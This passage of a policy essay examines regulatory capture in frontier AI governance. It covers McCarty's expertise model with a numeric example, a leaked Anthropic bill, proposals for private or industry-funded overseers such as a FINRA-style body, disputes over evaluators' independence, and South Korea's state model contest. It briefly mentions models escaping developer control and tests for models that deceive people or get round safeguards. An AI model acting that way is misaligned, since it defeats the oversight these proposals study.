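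Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think US AI policy was already captured, but a majority feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed firms using regulation against competitors.

### How an honest regulator ends up deferring

The channels above all involve somebody trying to exert influence, but the political scientist Nolan McCarty showed that regulation can tilt toward industry for a simpler reason. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty 2013) starts from the debate that followed the 2007 financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the banks, and others wanted the government to leave them alone. A middle group, which largely won, wanted to keep the industry's structure and give regulators more capacity to monitor it.

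The middle course works only if regulators can understand what they monitor. In McCarty's account, the more complex an industry is, the more its regulator must rely on firms for specialised knowledge, and the firms can use that reliance to get their way. McCarty calls this advantage "expertise rents", and it lasts as long as the regulator has no easier way to find out the truth. This can happen even when the regulator wants only what is best for the public. Going along with the firms may even be the right choice if the alternatives are banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

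A small example with invented numbers, modeled on a 1982 article about strategic communication by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows how this can happen. Suppose a regulator must choose how loose a safety rule should be, on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 1 (loosest). The right answer is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The firm knows the right answer but always wants a rule looser than that by some amount *b*. The public's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen rule and the right one, so a large mistake is much worse than a small one.

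A regulator that knows nothing does best by choosing 0.5. Its average loss is the variance of a uniform distribution, 1/12, or about 0.083. If it lets the firm decide instead, the rule is always wrong by *b*, and the loss is *b*². (This assumes the firm can go a little past 1 when the right answer is near the top of the scale.) If the regulator has staff who can tell which half of the scale the right answer lies in, its loss falls to 1/48, or about 0.021, because halving the width of the range divides the variance by four.

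The regulator can also listen to the firm but keep the decision. It cannot just subtract *b* from what the firm asks for, because a firm that expected this would ask for more. Suppose that *b* is 0.2. The firm can then credibly reveal at most whether the right answer is above or below 0.1. The regulator would choose the middle of the range the firm indicates, which is 0.05 for the lower range and 0.55 for the upper. When the right answer is exactly 0.1, the firm wants 0.3, which is halfway between the two, so it has nothing to gain by lying. But the message carries little information, and the average loss is still about 0.061.

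| What the regulator does when *b* = 0.2 | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Chooses without information | 0.083 |
| Listens to the firm but keeps the decision | 0.061 |
| Lets the firm decide | 0.040 |
| Relies on its own expert staff | 0.021 |

A regulator with no experts would be right to defer to the firm, because deference gives better results than ignorance or sceptical listening. Every rule would still be 0.2 looser than it should be, and from outside this would look just like capture, even though nobody had taken a bribe or hoped for a job. Only a regulator with its own expert staff can do better by refusing to defer. This ranking depends on *b*, the gap between what the firm wants and what the public wants. Deference is worse than ignorance once *b* exceeds about 0.29, and it beats having expert staff only if *b* is below about 0.14.

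The illustration leaves out the cost of the staff and assumes that the firm knows the right answer. Wallach objects to a similar assumption in McCarty's model, that firms fully understand the social costs of their actions. He also objects to the assumption that a regulator can get accurate knowledge by spending enough. Both objections apply strongly to AI, since developers are often surprised by their own models. If the firm also makes mistakes, the loss from deferring to it is greater than *b*². But hiring staff may also reduce uncertainty less than it does in the illustration.

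Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, where regulation serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation. They think strong capture is rare. McCarty's mechanism usually produces the weak kind, so abolishing the regulator would be a poor response. McCarty recommends that agencies in complex fields give key staff training and careers that do not depend on the industry. Shapiro regards a strong civil service as a defence that writers on capture have neglected. Splitting oversight among several agencies could worsen the problem McCarty describes by spreading scarce experts more thinly, though some economists favour it because firms would find it harder to collude with them all.

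McCarty's argument therefore supports only part of the case for distance. A regulator that keeps away from firms and has no experts of its own is in the top row of the table.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. For critics of the industry, this was a strong example of a firm trying to write its own rules, though the draft did contain real duties.

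*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours. A laboratory could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

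Safety advocates compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected most to the Anthropic bill's rules on evaluators and on blocking. Evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or a set standard. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The ban on payment by result would not prevent this, because a laboratory could hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

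The court would decide every question about blocking a model without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of not issuing one. The department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models escaping containment and automated AI research.

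Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that lawmakers had wanted to see what the company's published proposals might look like as a bill. He wrote that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people take a bill a company circulates as a statement of what it is asking for.

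The court requirement can be read more sympathetically. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that wanted to protect itself after being targeted by a capricious executive branch. A hearing before a judge does protect a firm from an official with a grudge. But if the judge must decide a technical question afresh, the firm's experts will probably outnumber the government's, and the regulator loses much of its ability to refuse.

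Lawmakers had not adopted the draft, so it was an attempt at influence rather than capture. Outside critics got a promise of changes within days, but only because someone leaked the text. About six weeks later, Amodei proposed a power to block models through an administrative process, which answered some of the criticism.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

That later plan drew the opposite complaint. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called it "regulatory capture". According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and evaluation, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that companies making many small custom models could not.

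Critics have thus accused Anthropic of both main kinds of capture within two months. Sacks meant the kind Stigler described, in which established firms welcome rules that keep out newcomers. The critics of the leaked draft feared what Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture, in which firms weaken regulation to save themselves trouble. Moss and Carpenter think this kind is probably now more common.

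Fixed costs favour large firms, so Sacks has a point if the duties apply to small ones. But Amodei aimed the plan at frontier models, and a company that adapts a small model for its own business is not training one of those. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the argument about barriers to entry did not apply when a training run costs a billion dollars. VandeHei and Allen also report the counterargument that small models carry risks of their own, particularly if people can download and customise them with few safeguards. On that view, exempting small models would be dangerous, but including them would make Sacks's worry about costs more realistic.

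Wallach warns that people who allege capture often skip explaining why a policy is bad for the public. Sacks's charge has this weakness, since he identifies who might gain from the rules but does not show that the public would lose, and a rule can be worth having even if it raises the cost of entry.

Sacks's positive proposal would also keep regulators at a distance. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September he told the two companies to slow down on their own if they were worried. He refused to support suspending competition law, which he said would let them form a cartel, or creating an approval process that would replace product liability. He also questioned METR's independence.

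Liability has an advantage here because a court that hears one case has no lasting relationship with the firm, and liability doesn't require an agency that the firm could capture. But it mostly applies after the harm is done. A company that expects a catastrophe would bankrupt it may take too little care, because it could never pay the full damages. Someone would also still have to explain the model to the court, which again raises the problem of who has the expertise.

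### Watchdogs, cooling-off periods and bright lines

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that repeated dealings between a regulator and a firm can lead to both cooperation and capture. The two can build enough trust for the firm to admit problems and the regulator to forgive honest mistakes, but the same trust lets them strike bargains at the public's expense. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public interest group as a third party, an arrangement they called tripartism. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to take the firm to court. Other groups could compete to replace it, in case the firm captured that group too.

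For AI, this would help outsiders see deals before they are done. They usually can't, which is why the leak was so useful. Secrecy is the main obstacle. A watchdog could not publish details of a new hacking technique, and the government might not let it see them at all. Security clearances for a few of its staff would help, but the public would then have to trust them.

It may also be hard to find a watchdog that is both knowledgeable and independent. Academic researchers often need companies' money or computing power. At a conference on AI ethics, one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees asked a group of people who were all very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had. Drawing on a study of programmes that represent consumers before regulators, Moss and Carpenter add that such representatives do better if they share a purpose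 and have both expertise and public legitimacy. Shared purpose looks unlikely in AI, where Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews produced 14 different goals for regulation. Even so, a watchdog that can sue is a much better check than a committee that can only advise, and it can notice what an agency and a firm have both stopped questioning even if it is not perfectly neutral.

Cooling-off periods stop officials from joining a regulated firm for some time after they leave government. They weaken the temptation to please a future employer, but they also put off recruits, and Wei and colleagues caution that governments have to weigh them against the need for technical staff. The trade-off is especially difficult for frontier AI because so few firms build the most capable models. Even a ban covering only firms whose models an official has examined might close off most of the relevant jobs. A year's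 absence also sets people back further in a field that changes so quickly. Governments would do better to pay people well during the ban, or to make a government career good enough that fewer want to leave. Cooling-off periods do nothing to stop officials from coming to share the industry's outlook, which can happen without any plan to change jobs.

Bright-line rules leave officials little discretion, so firms have less to influence. An outsider who knows little about AI can check whether a company submitted a model for testing or reported an incident within 72 hours. The drawback is that a badly chosen rule stays in place. In the illustration above, a fixed rule chosen without information is the worst option when *b* is 0.2, but when the firm's and the regulator's interests are far apart, it is better than letting the firm decide.

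Firms can also influence where a fixed threshold is set. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the computing-power thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. The leaked bill also set a fixed threshold, but that one restricted the government, which could not act below $1 billion or 50 people.

Bright-line rules seem best suited to procedural questions whose answers change slowly, such as who must submit a model, how soon, and what evaluators may see. They seem less suited to judging whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, which a regulator without its own experts would have to ask the firm.

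## The case for private oversight under public supervision

A third view is that specialised private bodies should employ the experts and test the models, while the state licenses these bodies, supervises their work and steps in when they fail. Supporters think that governments hire and adapt too slowly to do the testing themselves, at least while AI is changing this fast. They disagree about whether several overseers should compete for firms' business or the industry should have only one.

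### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the competitive version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and require AI firms to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. These regulators would work out how to achieve those outcomes and compete to do it well and cheaply.

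*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on this idea but makes it voluntary. A developer could submit to oversight by a government-authorised private body. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort liability (claims for damages in court) when customers misused its models. Other claims, such as those under consumer protection law, would still be possible.

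Some of Ball's objections to a government regulator are political. AI firms might capture it, but so might lawyers, health companies, broadcasters and others whose businesses AI threatens, because a single regulator would give them one place to lobby for slowing AI down. Other objections are practical. Governing AI will probably require using AI, and agencies adopt new technology late. Congress also underfunds even work that both parties support. Ball's example is the bureau that enforces chip export controls, which had outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut in 2025. Firms also may not trust a government regulator with commercial secrets, and competition law makes it risky for them to share safety information directly with one another.

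Ball doesn't count recruitment among the problems peculiar to government, acknowledging that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired able people despite rigid pay scales and slow procedures. Keeping people may be harder. The director of the American institute, since renamed CAISI, resigned after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

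The weakness of competition is that a developer may want the certificate more than a thorough examination. Critics of Anthropic's leaked bill made the same complaint about letting laboratories choose their own evaluators. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, such as allowing the government to withdraw a lax body's authorisation, but this would require officials to notice that the body was lax.

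### How FINRA works

The alternative is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a public regulator's supervision. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit, funded by members' fees, that writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. Its board must have more governors representing the public than the industry.

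Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion shuts a firm out of that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can inspect brokers itself. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably did not let a private body expel a firm on its own.

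A brokerage cannot choose a more lenient alternative to FINRA, which avoids the main danger of competing certifiers. But no rival can replace FINRA if it performs badly, so a lot depends on how well the SEC supervises it.

### The Hassabis proposal and what became of it

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would operate under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Industry would provide most of the money, so that the body could afford first-rate staff and enough computing power for large tests. The body would set the benchmark scores above which a model counted as "frontier-class", and any such model could be subject to review, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public.

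Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for review up to thirty days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other serious risks, and would look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. The body would initially develop its tests with the laboratories, and later write secret ones that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the process had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

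Thirty days is a maximum, so a laboratory could offer much less time during the voluntary period. The review, like existing voluntary tests, might also miss models that a laboratory used only internally. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted the plan with Amodei's preference at the time for a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, listed two rivals, Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who praised the idea. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis said talks with the administration sounded very positive and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott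 Bessent had helped develop.

The White House plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

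The three companies carried on, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to create it without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Little news of it has emerged since, and it is unclear whether they will meet that schedule.

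SAFA would set standards for outside testing and incident reports, and would accredit auditors. The companies had not decided whether it should also test models itself, though 李 reports that some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources to do all the testing. They also had not settled what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. The plan kept FINRA's industry funding but not its public supervisor, and no law would require companies to join, so it would be a much weaker form of self-regulation than brokers face.

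Other companies also had reasons to object. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quoted the head of the Canadian AI firm Cohere, who accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in SAFA's first round of assessments, but its standards could apply to them later, and they might then have to meet rules their competitors had written. In the securities industry, the SEC can refuse to approve such a rule, but nobody would have that power over SAFA.

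### Who pays the examiner

In July, when public supervision still looked likely, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) identified five problems a FINRA-style body would have to solve: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

Their warning about independence draws on the example of credit-rating agencies, private firms that judge how likely borrowers are to repay. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities could choose whichever agency offered the best rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

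Government rules had made these ratings more valuable by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. These private opinions therefore had legal consequences, but until shortly before the crisis, federal officials barely supervised how the agencies formed them.

Ball's scheme resembles this most closely, since several bodies would compete for developers' business and a certificate would bring legal protection. That protection would cover only misuse by customers, though, so a developer would still have some reason to want faults found. Developers could not shop around if there were only one body, but it would still depend on its members' fees. A public majority on the board helps, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually move the board away from public priorities.

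They would instead keep industry money out of any decision about what counts as "safe" or "tested", and let companies pay for shared testing tools. This looks like a stronger safeguard than the board, because a company that pays for computers has less influence over the pass mark. But someone else has to pay the people who set it. Ball expects philanthropists to fund private oversight generously, although a body that depended on a few donors would have trouble staying independent of them.

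### Secrets, allies and uncertain measurements

AI evaluators would soon uncover information that is itself a national security asset, which FINRA's examiners do not. With early access to every laboratory's models, their organisation would also become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. If the government drew it deep into classified work, it could become an arm of the intelligence services without their usual protections. But dangerous abilities might go unexamined until an adversary found them if the government kept it too far from that work. A private body with no security clearances would have been an awkward place to send findings such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December.

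Secrecy also makes it harder to win trust abroad. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would readily accept an American body funded by American firms as the judge of international standards. The public may not trust it either if it tests for the risks that worry companies and security agencies but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

Access and talent would limit a private body as much as a public one. It too would have to compete with the laboratories for staff, and companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. An industry-funded body could pay salaries closer to the laboratories', which is probably its clearest advantage over an agency, but it would still need a law to guarantee access.

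Changing which institution oversees AI helps least with the problem of measurement. Benchmarks become less informative as models improve, and testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are. FINRA's examiners and nuclear inspectors have definite rules to check, but AI evaluators mostly don't. Competition among private bodies might help, because they could try different methods, but somebody would still have to judge which method worked.

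### The dispute over trusted evaluators

By September 2026 the choice of evaluators had become a political argument. The White House favoured letting industry police itself, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety-testing groups were too close to the top AI companies.

Critics focused particularly on METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. Critics also objected to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously. METR replied that it took no funding from frontier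 laboratories and that Christiano had joined the board only after the investigation ended.

That answers the suspicion about money, and none of these ties shows that METR softened a finding. The worry about a shared outlook is harder to answer, and replacements are hard to find in such a small field. According to 李, the candidates for SAFA's scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Christiano, who also advises CAISI, though SAFA's planners had not approached everyone on their list. A private overseer and a public one could therefore rely on the same person.

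The alternatives have different conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients and has a reason to keep them happy. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Rivals have the knowledge to do this, but they could mark each other down to gain an advantage, or go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment.

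### How much expertise the supervisor needs

In the earlier illustration, the public's average loss was 0.040 if the firm decided and 0.021 if the regulator relied on its own staff. A private overseer that knew as much as the firm, but wanted rules only 0.1 looser than the public did instead of the firm's 0.2, would reduce the loss to 0.010. If the overseer came to depend on the firm's business, however, its preferences could drift toward the firm's, and the loss would rise back toward 0.040. A government with no experts might not notice. It would be deferring to the overseer instead of the firm, much as critics say US aviation officials deferred to Boeing after delegating safety checks to it.

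Supervising a private body should take fewer officials than testing every product, but how many fewer depends on the number of products. Suppose the body approves 100 products a year, ten of which should have failed. If officials retest ten of the 100 at random, and their tests are reliable, they have about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. If the body instead approves ten frontier models, one of which should have failed, officials would have to retest seven to have a similar chance. Delegation spares them 90 tests in the first case and three in the second.

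FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so its work is closer to the first case, while frontier AI is closer to the second. Rather than choose at random, officials could inspect the overseer's methods, follow up complaints from its staff, or concentrate on the models that worried them most. This would take less computing power than repeating the tests, but the officials would have to be about as skilled as the people they were checking.

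One rival plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), accepts this and keeps the most important judgements in government. NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would then check whether companies had those safeguards in place. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which assumes that they already employ, or could quickly find, people who know what makes a model dangerous.

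## The case for the state as partner, funder or owner

A fourth view of how states and AI firms should be tied is that a government that needs people who know what makes a model dangerous could get them by helping to build models. A state that funds a technology, buys it or owns part of it sees designs and failures that an ordinary regulator hears about late, if at all. It also has more bargaining power, because a firm that wants public money has a reason to accept conditions. Most of the scholars behind this view studied economic growth, so their evidence is better on getting firms to perform than on getting them to be careful.

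### Public money in return for performance

*Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden's study of how South Korea industrialised, is the best-known account of reciprocity. Amsden argued that nearly every country that industrialised late subsidised its firms, and that Korea stood out for what it demanded in return. The government had taken over the commercial banks in 1961, so it decided which firms got cheap long-term loans. In exchange, it set those firms targets, above all for exports, and it did not rescue every firm that failed. When Shinjin, once the country's leading carmaker, ran into financial trouble in the 1970s, its share of the business went to Daewoo.

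Export targets suited South Korean officials with limited technical knowledge. Foreign customers had no reason to buy bad cars to please the South Korean government, so export sales were a fairly reliable measure of quality that anyone could understand. AI safety has no comparable measure. A model's sales don't show whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, so a government that offered support in exchange for safety would have to judge the results itself or pay someone who could.

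The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments take many of the biggest early risks in technology and then ask for too little in return. The internet, satellite positioning and touchscreens all drew on public research before Apple combined them in the iPhone. Mazzucato also points to two US energy loans. The federal government guaranteed $535 million for the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, and lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid early. Taxpayers covered Solyndra's failure but got little beyond interest from Tesla's success. The Tesla loan gave the government a claim on shares only if the company failed to repay.

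Mazzucato therefore wants conditions on public money. In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (2023), Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik discuss conditions on who can afford the product, what direction the work takes, how the state shares in profits and how much the firm reinvests. A government could adapt these to AI by providing a grant or chips only if the firm gives testers a version of its model without safeguards, or gives notice before a large training run. The government would have to agree the terms before paying, because it has less bargaining power once the firm has the money.

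Critics reply that the famous examples look obvious only in hindsight, and that private firms paid for much of the work of turning public research into products. Strict conditions may also deter the best firms. That is the more serious problem for frontier AI, since a laboratory with plenty of private investors can turn the offer down.

### What three partnerships gave the American state

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gave the state the most capacity. The US Army ran it from 1942 at a cost of about $2 billion, owned the factories and was the only customer. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up any patents. When a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over in 1947, the state already had the plants, the materials and many of the people who understood them.

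Ownership gave the government the right to see everything, but it still depended on the caution of private engineers. Physicists had planned a reactor with about 1,500 fuel channels, and DuPont's staff insisted on room for 500 more in case something went wrong. In 1944 the first large reactor shut itself down because a by-product was absorbing the neutrons that kept it running. The operators used the extra channels to add enough fuel to overcome this.

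The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958, intervenes much less directly. It owns no laboratories and relies on about a hundred programme managers, who usually come from universities, industry or other parts of government and leave after three to five years. Erica Fuchs described their methods in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010). Managers bring leading researchers together to look for promising directions, then fund separate groups to work on a common theme and get them to share results at workshops. DARPA's backing also helps persuade other funders that an idea is worth pursuing. Fred Block, in *Swimming Against the Current* (2008), saw this as part of a "hidden developmental state" in which American officials act as brokers between scientists, firms and investors.

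DARPA kept the state informed about who could do what and gave it some influence over where a field went next. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) uses the internet as the example. In 1969 four university computers exchanged the first message over ARPANET, a DARPA network, and for two decades private firms worked within a framework the state had designed. DARPA's managers serve short terms, which keeps their knowledge current but also sends them back to the industry they have been funding. DARPA also cannot forbid a firm to sell the results of the research.

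Fourteen American chip-makers, worried about Japanese competition, formed the SEMATECH consortium in 1987 to improve manufacturing. DARPA contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. Members sent their own engineers to work there but were reluctant to share their best manufacturing methods with rivals, so the consortium turned to helping the companies that supplied their equipment. Some smaller chip-makers complained that SEMATECH served the large ones.

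American chip-makers recovered, but it is hard to say how much SEMATECH contributed. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that its members had cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year. That might mean they had stopped duplicating one another's work, or that public money had partly replaced private money. The state gained a standing forum and a view of the industry's technical plans, but the members largely set the agenda. The state lost any leverage its funding had provided when that funding ended in 1996.

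### Frontier AI did not start in a public laboratory

Private firms built frontier AI with their own resources. Kim cites a Stanford estimate that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. Private investors had been slow to fund the early internet, but they recognised the commercial promise of machine learning early, and a few companies already had the necessary data and talent. Governments therefore could no longer tell where the technology was heading, although Kim adds that the firms do not fully know either.

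Late entry also weakens a government's bargaining position. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state cannot both get the most out of private experts and keep the most control over them. They studied American policy on autonomous weapons, but their reasoning about leverage applies more widely. In-house capacity gives a state control because firms know it could manage without them, and contracts give it control because it can stop paying. Close collaboration works best when the private sector has no clear lead and officials are not very worried about control, and neither is true of frontier AI. Johansen and Kruck add that the faster a technology changes, the fewer assets the state has to offer a firm.

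Kim doubts that a government has to build a technology to govern it. When genetically modified crops arrived in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to show that a product was safe, without setting up rival research programmes. The example counts against the stronger claims for partnership, but governments still needed expertise. Someone in government had to read the safety evidence, and biology departments had trained plenty of people who could. Few people outside the AI laboratories can evaluate such evidence for frontier models.

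A government in a country without a leading laboratory has something to offer its firms, because they are short of money and chips.

### South Korea's contest to build a national model

South Korea, whose computer industry did best in Evans's comparison, is trying a version of the old bargain on AI. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), a contest to build foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) began in June 2025. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams and set a target of at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models.

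The rules resemble Amsden's reciprocity. The ministry supplies chips and data, evaluates the teams three times and keeps only two, which it will support until the end of 2027 (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). The target also moves, because the ministry compares the teams' models with those released in the previous six months.

The ministry has enforced the rules against large firms. In January 2026 it dropped the game company NC's AI arm and Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest search company. It ruled that Naver's model relied too heavily on components from the Chinese company Alibaba to count as home-grown. A start-up, Motif Technologies, later joined the three remaining teams. In August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부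 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) gives the scores for that round.

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average of four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Experts' judgement | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users' judgement | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

No team came first in all three parts, and none reached 30 points on the benchmarks. Each remaining team got about 1,000 chips for six months, which would cost roughly 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent.

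Motif objected to its elimination. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. But the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. If the ministry converted index scores proportionally, Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage was worth only 2.5 points, which a slightly worse rating from experts or users could cancel. Officials said that Motif had done less well on usability. They refused to publish the detailed scores, saying they might unfairly harm a company, and Motif was not reinstated.

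The contest shows a state turning firms down, which many governments find difficult. It also shows how much harder reciprocity is without a measure like exports, because nobody outside the ministry can check whether Motif deserved to lose. The ministry also said it would consult the three companies it was about to evaluate before settling the method for the third round. Those companies may well know how to improve the test, but they also have an interest in what it rewards.

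### From contest to part-owner

The original target now looks out of reach. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that officials think the competition changed after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April. The contest will still name its two winners in February 2027, but the government plans a second, much larger programme from March.

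*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a plan for the state to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in equity, possibly through a special company that brings the country's leading developers together. About 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and the rest would buy training data. Private investors would have to match the money, and the public would share in any returns, much as Mazzucato recommends. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, considers parity with the richest American firms unrealistic but hopes to come close to the best open Chinese models.

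Ryu said that the contest had stigmatised the losers, and that the firms taking part had told the ministry they would need to pool resources to compete at the frontier. The firms may be right, because dividing scarce chips among rivals is a poor way to train one very large model. But pooling would end the competition that let officials compare firms and drop the weakest, and a state that has put $3.5 billion into a single company will find it hard to withdraw support.

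The penalty for losing was already fairly mild. Naver Cloud lost its place in January, but The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reported in September that its consortium had won a separate state-backed project. The finalists of the current contest may get priority in the new programme, though Ryu said concern for them must not distort how the government allocates resources. Applications are due to open in December, so firms will also have to apply before they know who won the current contest. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University questions whether the first project has a purpose if the second succeeds, because companies and public bodies would probably use the better model.

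The main benefit for regulation so far is that officials and their outside judges have had practice examining several large models closely and repeatedly. But the most capable models Koreans use come from abroad, and funding LG or Upstage gives the ministry no leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The ministry that pays also enforces

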